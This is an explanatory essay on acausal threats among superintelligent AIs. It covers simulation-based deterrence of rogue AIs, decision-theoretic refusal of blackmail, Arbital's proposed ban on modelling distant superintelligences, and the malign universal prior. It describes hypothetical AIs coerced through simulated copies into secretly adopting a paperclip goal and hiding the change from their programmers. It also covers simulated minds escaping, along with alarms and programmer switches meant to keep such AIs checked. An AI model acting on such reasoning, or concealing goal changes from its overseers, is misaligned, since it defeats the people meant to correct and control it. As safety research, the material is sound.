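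The problem is serious even if friendly AIs can run far more copies than a hostile one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hostile AI can run a trillion copies and the friendly AIs together can run a million times as many. If the friendly AIs protect ten billion people equally, each person gets 100 million copies. The hostile AI can put its whole trillion into one person, outnumbering that person's friendly copies by 10,000 to 1. A million-to-one advantage is not enough when it is split equally among more than a million people, and Turchin wants to protect every possible person.

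The hostile AIs would have trouble targeting the same victim. They cannot tell each other whom to target, and Turchin argues that any acausal agreement they could work out would be equally available to the friendly AIs. Each would therefore choose its own victim, so the tactic would take only a few people from the friendly side. His study leaves out how the friendly AIs would respond to the tactic, and it lists losing the war as a possible failure. Turchin also warns that an error in a project so similar to what it is meant to prevent could cause an s-risk, so he would leave the decision to a superintelligence already proven benevolent.

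### Nelson's offer to rogue AIs

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed influencing the AI that does the harm. The rogue AI in his example has only one goal, to calculate a number to 400 decimal places, and will destroy humanity to use the Earth as material for a computer. Such an AI is indifferent to people, so it neither makes threats nor has reversed values.

Nelson imagined that in 2040 people would build either a friendly AI or this rogue one. He would publicly promise in 2007 that if they built the friendly AI, he would later ask it to simulate the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. If the simulated AI tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished the calculation. If it held back and found a harmless method, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI would have read the promise on the internet. It could not rule out being the simulated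 one, so it might hold back too.

A LessWrong commenter later wrote out the rogue AI's choice in terms of probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the AI is real, it has a 99% chance of finishing the calculation if it destroys humanity and a 98% chance if it does not. Let q be the probability that it is in the simulation, where attacking would prevent it from finishing. Its chance of finishing is then 0.99 × (1 − q) if it attacks and 0.98 if it holds back, since holding back works equally well in the simulation. Holding back is better when q is above about 1%.

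In Nelson's story, people build only one of the two AIs, but if the many-worlds interpretation is right, both might exist, in different branches. The friendly AI would then be simulating a rogue AI that really exists in another branch, and could save the people there through its policy.

Nelson (2007) thought this was unlikely to work but worth pursuing because so much was at stake, and listed ways it might fail in *Things that could go wrong*. The AI might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation, or its makers might have programmed it to assume that it was not. Michael Vassar added in a comment that the AI might think some other kind of simulation more likely, one in which sparing people brought no reward. The writer Gwern suggested to Nelson that the AI might use more and more computing power to see whether its world ran out of it.

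Nelson (2012) revised the list in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*. Simulating a rogue AI might require too many resources or break a future society's ethical rules, and the AI might escape. A rogue AI might also regard the scheme as coercion and have a policy of ignoring or retaliating against coercion. Nelson observed that people never change what they do because of arguments that they might be in a simulation, and that powerful AIs might have the same reasons not to. He had already guessed in 2007 that Elga himself would not surrender in the villain's place.

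The size of the reward also matters. An AI whose goal is to finish one calculation gives up very little by sparing humanity, but one that aims to control as much of the universe as possible may lose something with every concession. Nelson noted that this loss could exceed anything we would be willing to offer. A paperclip-making AI might not count simulated paperclips as real ones, in which case the friendly AI would have to make real ones to reward it.

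Nelson tried to limit the resources required. In a version called the Open Promise, people would promise to keep whichever promise an AI later chose as the best they could have made. That promise could use no more than about 0.001% of their resources and could not require anything blatantly unethical. But a rogue AI might have any of a great many goals, and a critic of Turchin's forum post thought there were too many for any general strategy of deterrence to make sense. The friendly AI could respond by simulating a random sample, so that no rogue AI could rule out being in it. However, the more possible goals there are, the lower each AI's probability of being simulated, and in the example that probability has to stay above 1%.

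In discussions of Nelson's idea, some participants revised it more thoroughly by recasting it as acausal trade. Friendly and rogue AIs simulate each other and cooperate: the rogue AI spares the people in its branch, and in return the friendly AI completes the rogue AI's calculation in the other. This doesn't depend on a human promise or on the rogue AI being unsure where it is, but the rogue AI has to care about calculations in other branches.

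Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, revised the proposal differently. He worried that a rogue AI might not believe that anyone would build a friendly AI, or that a friendly AI could simulate it. In his version, the rogue AI need only suspect that somebody might be testing it, and should then spend a millionth of its resources on treating people well. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, this would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. Removing the friendly AI makes the argument easier for a rogue AI to accept, but the argument is then no longer a countermeasure a friendly AI could take.

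A LessWrong user raised an objection to the original proposal. Before a rogue AI looks at the outside world, it could alter itself so that it cannot understand such threats. A friendly AI that simulated it would find the alteration already made and the threat useless. The rogue AI would have committed itself first, even though it came later. Another commenter answered that the friendly AI could switch off the simulated AI regardless. With the numbers above, a rogue AI that alters itself this way and attacks still has a success rate of only 0.99 × (1 − q), so the alteration is a mistake whenever q is above about 1%.

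That answer requires the friendly AI to keep running and switching off simulated AIs that can no longer respond, which is as stubborn as the behaviour it is trying to overcome. The objection is much weaker against the cooperative version, because a rogue AI that blinded itself to a trade would lose the benefits of the trade and so has no reason to do it.

Whether Nelson's friendly AI is itself making a threat depends on what the rogue AI values. If the rogue AI cares about the calculation wherever it takes place, the simulation can only help it. Without the simulation, nobody would have done the calculation in the friendly AI's branch, so switching it off merely withholds a reward. If the rogue AI cares only about succeeding in whatever world it is in, the scheme lowers its best available chance of success from 99% to 98%, and it could reasonably call this coercion. Turchin's forum comments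 are less ambiguous, since he wanted friendly AIs to simulate hostile ones and *punish* them for doing harm. A friendly AI that caused suffering for this purpose would be making a threat, even if its aims were good.

Rewarding restraint is most promising with the indifferent AI that Nelson had in mind, because that AI would have destroyed people for its own reasons and the reward changes what it does. It could work on an AI with reversed values only if that AI also wanted something besides harm, since otherwise the friendly AI would have nothing acceptable to offer. With a threatener the reward would backfire, because rewarding it for holding back is giving in to the threat. A friendly AI that made such offers would have to work out which AIs would do harm even if no reward were offered, and threateners would have every reason to pretend to be among them.

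## The case for refusing and doing nothing more

Countering threats takes matter, computing power and detailed knowledge of hostile AIs. On a simpler view, a friendly AI needs none of this if it never gives a threatener what it demands. In the condition for a profitable threat, p is the chance that the target complies. If a threatener correctly predicts that our AI will never comply, p is zero and the condition becomes 0 > c + m, which can't hold. Our AI then keeps its stars, and the threatener has no reason to make the threat, because it would use resources to model our AI and carry out the harm without gaining anything.

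Once a threat exists, giving in often leads to a better outcome than refusing. An AI that compared the outcomes afresh each time would give in, and a good predictor would know this. Defenders of refusal therefore need to explain why a rational AI would refuse even then.

### Choosing a rule instead of an act

The explanation comes from updateless decision theory. Under most decision theories, an agent takes account of what it has observed and then picks the best act. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, says that the best agent is the one with the best policy, or plan for every possible observation, judged by the beliefs it held before observing anything. Choosing a whole policy this way is called policy selection.

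Wei Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in 2009. In that version, the agent picked the best output for whatever input it had received. Dai soon revised the theory so that the agent picks the whole policy at once, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the procedure. The agent gives each policy f the score

EU(f) = the sum, over all possible histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E).

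Here U(E) is how much the agent values the history E, and M(f, E) is how likely it thinks E is if it follows the policy f. The agent finds the policy with the highest score before it looks at any input, then follows it when an input arrives.

One of Dai's examples shows that an updateless agent can give up money it could have kept. An AI has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it gives the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. An AI that sees heads and then picks the best act will keep its money, so it ends up with $100 however the coin lands. An AI whose policy is to pay has nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. The updateless AI therefore pays. Refusing a threatener can also mean accepting a loss in one situation because the policy of refusing does better overall.

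### A worked example

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies policy selection to blackmail. In its example, an AI has become rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher has the AI's source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release, and the AI can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI would pay.

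| The AI's policy | What the researcher does | Cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after a release | Releases the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse after a release | Keeps the virus back | Nothing |

Once the virus is out, paying saves the AI at least $50 million, but the virus gets out only if the AI is the kind that pays. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI that refuses is acting as if it cannot tell whether it is seeing the virus or is the researcher's prediction of what it would do. If it is the prediction, its refusal keeps the virus from getting out.

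Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher sometimes predicts the AI's response wrongly. Suppose the researcher always releases the virus against an AI that would pay, and releases it by mistake with probability e against one that would refuse. Refusing then costs an average of $150 million × e, which is less than the $100 million cost of paying as long as e is below two-thirds.

There is much less room for error when the demand is small compared with the harm. In a similar example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and the target loses $1,000,000 if it doesn't pay, so the break-even error rate is 0.1%. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average and should refuse even with the blackmail letter in its hand. At 0.11% it would lose $1,100 and should pay. (The paper prints this rate as 0.011%, apparently by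 mistake.)

Policy selection supports refusing threateners that predict the friendly AI well, but it does not directly justify refusing all threateners, whatever harm they threaten. This is a problem for the view that the AI should always refuse, because a hostile AI might threaten enormous harm and ask for only a few stars. One argument for making no exceptions is that if an AI were known to give in to bad predictors, threateners would have a reason to become bad predictors.

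### Why the same AI can still trade

Policy selection also leads an agent to keep its bargains. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the traveller has nothing more to gain by paying. But the driver will almost always leave behind a traveller who wouldn't pay, and the traveller values survival at $1,000,000, so paying is the better policy.

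A driver who expects a refusal leaves, and the traveller dies, but the target of blackmail is better off if the blackmailer expects a refusal and leaves. Acausal trade resembles the driver's offer, because an AI that refused to give up the star in the earlier trade between universes would lose the civilisation.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky comparing an agent that refuses threats and does nothing more to a rock. A rock cannot respond to a threat, so nobody gains by threatening it. If an agent does worse than a rock, it should behave like one. But a rock can't trade either. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade but not to threats. He made an exception for opponents willing to accept a loss to punish a particular way of making decisions.

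### The claimed equilibrium

In 2010 Yudkowsky called his rule of accepting good trades and ignoring blackmail an obvious equilibrium, though he had no proof. The part about blackmail is easy to check in a simple case. In the earlier figures, the threatener gains 10 if the target complies, loses 2 if it carries out the threat, and loses 1 by modelling. Suppose that the target would lose 10 by complying and 15 from the threatened harm.

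| | The threatener makes the threat | The threatener does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The target's policy is to refuse | Target −15, threatener −3 | Both 0 |
| The target's policy is to comply | Target −10, threatener +9 | Both 0 |

If the target refuses and the threatener does nothing, they are in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing its policy alone. The threatener would lose 3 by making the threat, and the target would still have 0 if it switched to complying. But there is another equilibrium, in which the threatener always makes the threat and the target always complies. There, the target would lose a further 5 by refusing, and the threatener would give up 9 by stopping. A useful proof would have to show that the equilibrium without threats exists and that rational agents end up in it.

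In the virus example, the AI does well because the researcher responds to the AI's policy. If the researcher had first committed to releasing the virus whenever the AI refused, the AI would do better by giving in. When two agents can only predict each other, it is disputed which of them gets to commit first.

Nobody seems to have given a general proof since 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares showed that an agent following functional decision theory refuses in their example. They also said they knew of no fair dilemma in which the theory systematically does worse than a rival. By "fair" they meant roughly that the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that dilemma, but they had no formal definition, and they did not know whether their theory was optimal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that they judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. Someone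 who judges each act separately could agree that refusers do better and still call it irrational to refuse once the threat has been made.

Bargaining theorists have made some progress on reducing the incentive to make threats. In many standard models, how two parties divide a gain depends on their fallback, meaning what each would get if they failed to agree. Either party can then win a larger share by threatening to make failure worse for the other. In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor proposes milder fallbacks that leave less to gain from threats, but asks readers to treat the question as still open. Even with a complete rule for dividing gains fairly, someone would still have to show that distant AIs would follow it.

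Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds many of the usual arguments for this overconfident. Similarly, the argument for refusal is strong when the threatener predicts well and acts on its predictions, but it has not been extended to every kind of threatener.

### The harms that refusal leaves

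A refusal policy does not stop AIs with reversed values, deter threateners that predict badly, or help people whom a hostile AI is already harming. Defenders of refusal reply that yielding would not remove these harms either and would invite more.

They are clearly right about AIs with reversed values. Such an AI would accept our AI's stars and go on doing harm, unless it wanted something else more than the harm.

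Their reply also works fairly well for harm already under way. Suppose a hostile AI in another branch predicted that our AI would refuse and began to carry out its threat. The hostile AI would never find out if our AI gave in now, so giving in could end the harm only if the hostile AI had predicted that our AI would do so at this point. But if an AI predictably gives in once the harm starts, threateners have a reason to start it.

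The reply is weaker for threateners that predict badly. A hostile AI might commit to a threat on a rough guess that our AI will give in, then model our AI more closely and find that it won't. If the hostile AI then carries out the threat, it does harm that our AI might have prevented by complying. A hostile AI that wrongly concludes that our AI has complied, however, has no reason to harm anyone.

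Suppose, for illustration, that our AI loses 10 by complying and counts the threatened harm as a loss of 100. Every potential threatener would threaten an AI that complies, but only a fraction r of them would commit by mistake to threatening one that refuses. If their closer modelling is always right, the AI loses 10 per potential threatener by complying and an average of 100 × r by refusing. Refusing is the better policy when r is below 10%.

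Now suppose the closer modelling is right only 80% of the time. An AI that complies loses 10, and the harm still happens in 20% of cases, so its average loss is 30. If our AI refuses, the harm happens in 80% of cases where a threatener has committed itself, so its average loss is 80 × r. Refusing is better when r is below 37.5%. The table also gives the results for a much greater harm.

| Loss from the harm | Refusing is better if r is below (modelling always right) | Refusing is better if r is below (modelling right 80% of the time) |
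|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 37.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 25% |

Errors in the closer modelling therefore strengthen the case for refusal, because they make compliance less likely to prevent the harm. Refusal does worst against threateners that commit carelessly, then model our AI accurately, and threaten vast harm while demanding little. If more than one in a thousand potential threateners were like this, the AI in the bottom row would do better to comply. But the calculation assumes that the number of potential threateners stays the same. If a reputation for complying led other AIs to start making threats, the AI would lose more by complying, and refusal would still be the better policy at higher values of r.

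### What refusing and countering require

Refusal uses almost no resources, but when it fails to deter a threat, most of the resulting harm falls on people in other branches. Countering could help some of them if it worked, but relieving victims on the scale Turchin proposed would take enormous resources. Cancelling a threatener's gain would usually take far less. Countering can also give hostile AIs a new kind of influence. If our AI used matter to relieve distant victims, a hostile AI could harm people to make our AI use up its matter.

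An AI needs the right decision theory from the start to refuse reliably. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variation on their virus example. The researcher has a copy of the AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If the AI began with causal decision theory, it would not turn itself into an AI that refuses, because it would think that rewriting itself couldn't affect the copy. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the change, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying the researcher if the virus were released. Its makers therefore couldn't rely on it to correct the flaw. A hostile AI in another branch that knew only how our AI began would be in the same position as the researcher.

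Policy selection solves this problem only if the AI also recognises that the copy of its original code will make the same decision it does. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of this kind of reasoning.

Designers could instead try to make refusal part of the AI's goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI could publicly change its goal so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad by its own standards. An AI in another branch couldn't see this change and would have to infer it. The paper also warns that blackmail is hard to define, so an AI built never to give in might find it hard to stay willing to bribe some enemies to become allies. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* objects that a rule against responding to blackmail relies mostly on intuitions about what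 counts as blackmail.

An AI needs to know much more about hostile AIs to counter their threats than to refuse them. To cancel a threatener's gain, it must work out which threats were real, what the threatener wanted and how much people gave up in response. To relieve victims by Turchin's method, it also needs the right theory of personal identity and measure. An AI that refuses threats but wants to trade must model distant AIs too, at least well enough to tell an offer from a threat. An AI willing to give up all acausal trade could refuse every demand without knowing anything about who made it.

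## The case for not modelling hostile minds

An AI that never works out what a distant AI is threatening cannot give in to the threat. Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky and others explained problems in making AI safe, proposes that the first advanced AI should be one that "just does not think about aliens, period", unless its makers are extremely confident in its values and robustness. Such an AI would never consider a distant AI's threat, even to refuse it.

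The proposal turns Yudkowsky's 2010 advice to people into a requirement for designers. Its wording covers alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences, but its reasoning applies equally to a hostile AI that people built in another Everett branch.

### The four dangers

An AI trying to predict a hostile superintelligence might model it in so much detail that the model becomes a hostile superintelligence too. The model might then find a way to influence the AI running it, or the outside world. Arbital's rule against having a hostile superintelligence anywhere near us therefore covers simulated ones.

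The AI might also decide that it is probably in a simulation, so that its "true" surroundings are whatever the simulator wants them to be. Or it might give in to blackmail, as in Arbital's example, where the AI concludes that a paperclip-maker will do something very bad unless the AI adopts the goal of making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. The remaining danger is what Arbital calls mindcrime. A detailed model of an alien civilisation might contain sentient beings, and the AI could harm them in the course of its research.

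| Danger | What the AI's model must contain | Would a refusal policy help? |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated hostile mind gains influence | A working copy of the hostile mind | No |
| Coercion over what the AI takes to be its environment | An estimate of which simulations exist and what the simulator wants | No |
| Blackmail | A demand and a threat | Yes |
| Harm to sentient beings in the model | Minds detailed enough to suffer | No |

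A refusal policy is an answer only to blackmail, so an AI that reliably refused would still have reasons to avoid the subject.

### How a distant AI could change what ours believes

Environment coercion is Nelson's scheme in reverse, with a hostile AI running the simulations. With some invented numbers added to Yudkowsky's example of the keystrokes, the attack works like this:

1. Our AI receives keystrokes and looks for whoever caused them, because those are the people it should serve.
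2. It considers a distant AI that wants control of our part of the universe and could run copies of our AI to get it.
3. It assumes that the distant AI uses a logical decision theory. Such an AI would treat its decision to run copies as linked to our AI's prediction of that decision, so it would expect to influence our AI by running them.
4. Our AI concludes that 999,999 copies of it probably exist, all receiving the same keystrokes. It cannot tell which one it is, so it gives itself a 99.9999% chance of being a copy.
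5. For a copy, the distant AI is the real cause of the keystrokes, and it has arranged for the "programmers" to want paperclips. Our AI therefore makes paperclips.

Our AI reasons exactly as its copies do, so it obeys the distant AI too. Refusing demands does not protect it, because it never notices one and thinks it is obeying its programmers.

An AI that already knew its goal would have a defence against simulation. Suppose the original could achieve a trillion units of what it values and each simulated copy only one. If every instance acted as though it were the original, together they would gain a trillion units and give up less than a million. An AI that still has to learn its goal can't make this comparison, because it doesn't yet know whose wishes count. An AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition might have the same weakness, since it must learn what humanity would want from evidence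 that a simulator could fake.

### Elga's villain and the replies

The attack relies on our AI considering itself equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, as Elga thought his villain should. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that Elga's scenario resembled his own scheme.

The objection that our AI remembers its real programmers fails if every copy has the same memories, because the AI can't then use them to tell whether it is a copy. Elga answers a similar objection with the case of O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the boot of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten waking at 1:00. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he can't use his memory to work out the time.

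Elga's principle applies only to individuals who exist in the same possible world, which makes the attack harder. He calls it absurd to give equal weight to every situation that would feel the same, because you would then have to think you were as likely as not to be a brain in a vat. You may consider that very unlikely until you become confident that such brains exist.

If s is the probability that the distant AI really runs N copies, our AI's probability of being one of them is

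s × N / (N + 1),

which is always less than s. If s is 1%, even a trillion copies can't raise the probability above 1%. (This assumes that our AI doesn't treat its own existence as evidence that there are many AIs like it.) The distant AI therefore has to be one that our AI can predict with great confidence. Being in another branch would not by itself put the copies beyond Elga's principle, because the branches of a quantum multiverse presumably all belong to one possible world in his sense.

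The philosopher Brian Weatherson rejects the even split in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* He distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability (as in roulette), from uncertainty, where we don't (as with the price of copper in twenty years). He thinks that being unable to tell whether you are a copy is uncertainty. You can treat the two possibilities alike without giving each 50%, for instance by giving each a range of probabilities from 20% to 80%, or even from 0 to 100%.

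This also gives Weatherson a reply to Elga's coin argument, in which the original wakes on heads and the duplicate on tails. He compares the case to one where a man rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back, and you know nothing about the horses. If you hear that he won, you learn that the die matched the winning horse, so you become as unsure about the die as you were about the race. Likewise, someone who wakes after the coin toss should become as unsure about the coin as about who they are.

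Weatherson's other main objection involves infinitely many duplicates, each with its own serial number. An even split gives every number a probability of zero. But you certainly have one of the numbers, so under standard probability theory their probabilities must add up to one. Some theorists reject that requirement, and Weatherson regards the case as good evidence against the even split without calling it decisive. The objection could matter to an AI that thinks the multiverse may contain infinitely many copies of it.

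Azhar and colleagues told Elga that his coin argument was circular. He replied by email that one could accept the disputed step as a premise without defending it. They agreed that this would remove the circularity, but they did not find the premise appealing.

These replies make the attack less reliable but don't make our AI safe. An AI that could only place its chance of being a copy between 0 and 100% would still need a rule for deciding how to act, and a cautious rule might lead it to obey the simulator.

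### Hostile minds inside a rule for prediction

Hostile minds might affect an AI's beliefs even if it never set out to think about them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in 2016 about the universal prior (or Solomonoff prior), an idealised rule for prediction that favours short programs.

The rule starts with every computer program that outputs data. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. The rule discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data so far, then predicts the next piece of data from the weighted outputs of the rest.

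Suppose an AI uses this rule to predict what its camera will record. One program that fits the recordings simulates our universe and reads off what reaches the camera. Christiano worries about programs that simulate other universes, where intelligent beings have evolved and want to influence ours. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later account by Mark Xu, notes that the rules of a universe can be very short. Conway's Game of Life, for example, produces rich patterns from a few rules governing a grid of cells.

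The beings would look for places where someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions. In a passage reproduced in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, they sample civilisations at random, favouring those whose prior gives the beings' universe more weight and whose predictions are most worth corrupting. They could then work out what our camera records and write the same data somewhere in their universe where a short program could find it. The data would match ours until an important decision, when they would change it to suit themselves.

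The attack succeeds only if the program that reads their data is short enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program for our universe needs 300 bits for the laws of physics and 150 to locate the camera, while the program for theirs needs 320 bits for the laws and 100 to locate the false data. Theirs is 30 bits shorter, which gives it about a billion times the weight. If it were 30 bits longer, ours would have the greater weight by the same factor.

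*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why the beings' program might be shorter than the program for our universe. The universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the universe. The data could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the program for our universe needs bits to single out a camera. The beings write out data only for decision-makers worth influencing, so their program does much of this narrowing down without extra bits.

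A hostile AI in another Everett branch would share our laws of physics. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, one program could simulate both branches, and only the bits needed to locate the data would differ. Wei Dai considered a related case of two universes with the same laws but different starting conditions and argued that a trillion simulations in one could greatly outweigh the real planet in the other. But running a trillion simulations doesn't necessarily multiply their weight by a trillion, because it takes about 40 bits to specify one of them.

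*Changing my mind* gives reasons to doubt that the attack would work in practice. The other universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late date could take many bits. Those beings would need a strong wish to influence other universes and enough computing power to do it, and they might have to coordinate with rivals. Each important decision that passes without interference also counts against their program, although the AI might keep expecting interference for years.

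The universal prior is also impossible to compute, so *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* infers that the beings, who live inside a computer program, could never simulate anyone using it. They could simulate only people using a practical substitute. Such a substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe to reach one camera is extremely slow. The beings could therefore influence only the universal prior, whose users they could not predict well.

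A commenter answered that the beings might know enough about a prediction rule to exploit it without running it in full, just as an expert advising a government can learn to manipulate that government without building a copy of it. The commenter also denied that every useful rule favours speed, since physicists accept theories whose consequences take enormous computing power to work out. Nobody in the exchange showed that a practical rule would have the weakness, or ruled it out.

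Another commenter, on *Changing my mind*, suggested that the right decision theory would solve the problem, because an AI could refuse to do what the beings wanted, leaving them no reason to interfere. The reply was that an AI needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory, and corrupted beliefs look to the AI like ordinary facts. This is a serious problem for refusal. It is also one for Arbital's ban, because an AI forbidden to think about hostile minds could still be using predictions that they had influenced.

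### Christiano's reply to the ban

Christiano helped work out these scenarios, but he thought the case for the ban was weak. Some copies of the Arbital page omit the commenters' names, but *distant SIs* attributes a sceptical reply to him and the answer to Yudkowsky. Christiano was responding only to the danger that a simulated hostile mind would gain influence, which he found "really unconcerning" for three reasons.

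He thought the danger was real only if AI development on Earth was so slow that asking an AI to speculate about aliens became a much better way to build powerful AI than ordinary research. He already considered very slow development a dead end for other reasons. He also expected an AI with that much computing power to be thinking about how it should think. Its makers would then need it to judge its own robustness accurately, but they would essentially have to achieve that anyway.

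His remaining reason was credibility. AI researchers would dismiss this concern as crazy, so the evidence for it had to be especially strong. If people interested in AI safety kept raising weak concerns that sounded crazy, nobody would listen when they had a well-founded one.

Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind a different kind of AI, one whose makers have given it great computing power but limited its goals, so that it uses only a fraction of its capacity. If it thinks deeply about hostile superintelligences, it may come to contain a smaller mind that has no such limits. He largely accepted the point about credibility, saying that he would not put this problem high on a list for people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously.

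His example answers the claim about slow development well, because a limited AI might model a hostile mind however fast the field was moving. He did not directly answer the claim that an AI must judge its own robustness anyway. But an AI could judge its robustness well in general and still misjudge what a hostile superintelligence could do from inside one of its models, so a ban might be useful until its makers had tested that judgment.

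### Whether an AI could avoid the subject

A capable AI has ordinary reasons to think about aliens. Arbital's example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when the universe has so many places for them. An AI trying to explain its observations would naturally consider what advanced civilisations do. To prevent this, its designers would have to stop it from investigating a question whose answer might help it achieve its goals.

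In a comment on environment coercion, Christiano called it "pretty futile" to keep sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that people can imagine. The ban is also hard to define. Designers would have to specify which thoughts are about a distant superintelligence, and an AI would need some idea of the subject to recognise a forbidden thought. If the ban covered other branches, it might get in the way of useful work, because an AI studying how people could build a dangerous AI here would be learning what people in another branch might have built.

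A narrower ban on *detailed* models would be easier to follow. It could prevent harm to sentient beings in the AI's models and keep a hostile mind from emerging inside the AI. It would protect less against blackmail and environment coercion, since a rough idea of a distant AI's goals might be enough for either.

Yudkowsky also suggested alarms that would go off when an AI began to imagine distant superintelligences attacking it. He also proposed a direct signal, such as a switch that the programmers could press but a distant AI could not, so that the AI's beliefs about its surroundings could never cause a catastrophe unchecked. Nelson's list of ways his own scheme might fail suggests other defences. Designers could make the AI assume that its world is real, or give it a goal that refers only to things outside any simulation.

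Christiano was more optimistic about simple solutions like these. If an AI made only a few mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, people could correct them and limit the damage, as long as no small set of mistakes was disastrous. He warned that the same mistake might appear in all the AI's prediction systems at once and last until someone intervened. If the AI was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation, it might make tens of thousands of mistakes, but he thought a good learner would notice the pattern after about a hundred.

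The AI might need few checks to conclude that it is probably not in a simulation. Suppose a simulation would reveal itself half the time whenever the AI checked. Each uneventful check would halve the odds of being in one, so odds of 99,999 to 1 would fall below even after 17 checks. But a careful simulator would reveal nothing until after the one decision it cared about, so the AI would learn nothing from checking beforehand.

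In a reply that is evidently his, Yudkowsky questioned whether the AI's belief was a mistake. Simulating an early AI takes a superintelligence very little compute, so the distant AI might run a million copies. Almost every AI that believed it was a copy would then be right, and a safeguard that removed only false beliefs would not remove this one. Christiano's solution therefore works best if nobody runs the simulations, while the switch could work even if someone did.

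### Limited AIs and trusted ones

The ban applies to limited AIs, which carry out tasks for people. According to Arbital, no known task would require such an AI to think about distant superintelligences, so it would lose little by ignoring them. Arbital contrasts these AIs with a "Sovereign", an AI that acts autonomously on its own goals. A friendly AI that governed our future would be a Sovereign, and the ban would not apply to it if its makers had good reason to be extremely confident in it.

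Such an AI would have more to lose by avoiding the subject, because it would give up acausal trade and any chance of helping people in other branches. Its ignorance would also protect it less than a threatener's incentives suggest, because a threatener that wrongly expected it to notice a threat might carry out the threat anyway.

Arbital doesn't say what a trusted AI should do about the threats once it starts to think about them. The AI's makers may have to decide part of the answer beforehand, since they can't rely on the AI to correct a flawed decision theory by itself. If they had built only limited AIs that obeyed the ban, those AIs couldn't advise them on how their choice of decision theory would affect distant threateners.

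## The case for dismissing the problem

Several arguments suggest that distant AIs would never have a good reason to threaten a friendly AI. If so, it would need no countermeasures and no refusal policy. People have mostly used these arguments to reassure others frightened by Roko's idea. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, wrote that LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user with this fear about once a month.

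However, an argument for why humans can dismiss acausal threats might not apply to a friendly AI. The first commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that acausal threats between AIs and humans probably don't work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens once people have developed advanced AI, because that argument would then no longer apply.

### Nothing to gain by following through

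Once a target has refused, carrying out the threat uses resources and changes nothing, so Bob would spare Alice in the earlier example if he followed causal decision theory. In a 2014 statement that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to Roko's scenario.

The argument is stronger when the threatener is in another branch. A threatener in our own world might punish one target for refusing in order to frighten the next, or build a machine that punishes refusals automatically and make sure everyone sees it. Nobody here can see what an AI in another branch does or builds, so neither tactic could influence our AI. A hostile AI in another branch that followed causal decision theory would therefore have no reason to threaten ours.

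This argument applies equally to superintelligent and human targets, because it depends only on how the threatener reasons. But it works only against causal reasoners. Suppose the target complies with probability p₁ if the threatener would follow through and p₀ if it would not. Following through then raises the threatener's expected gain by (p₁ − p₀) × g, where g is what it gets from compliance. A causal reasoner in another branch treats the two probabilities as equal, so it expects to gain nothing. A threatener that follows a logical decision theory may think p₁ is higher, because a target that predicts it well would foresee whether it follows through. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, pointing out that most objections to defecting against a copy in the prisoner's dilemma are also objections to this argument.

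### Why a bluff would be better

A threatener does best if the target believes the threat and the threatener never has to carry it out. The threatener therefore has no reason to be sincere unless the target knows the threatener very well. Yudkowsky compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would most like to betray an opponent who cooperates because they expect cooperation in return. He said that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for acausal blackmail even if they tried.

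The earlier figures show how much the target would have to know. Let d be the probability that the target can tell a bluff from a sincere threat, and suppose that it refuses whenever it detects a bluff. If it otherwise has an even chance of complying, a sincere threatener expects g/2 − c/2, where c is the cost of carrying out the threat. A bluffer expects (1 − d) × g/2. Sincerity is the better plan only when

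d × g > c.

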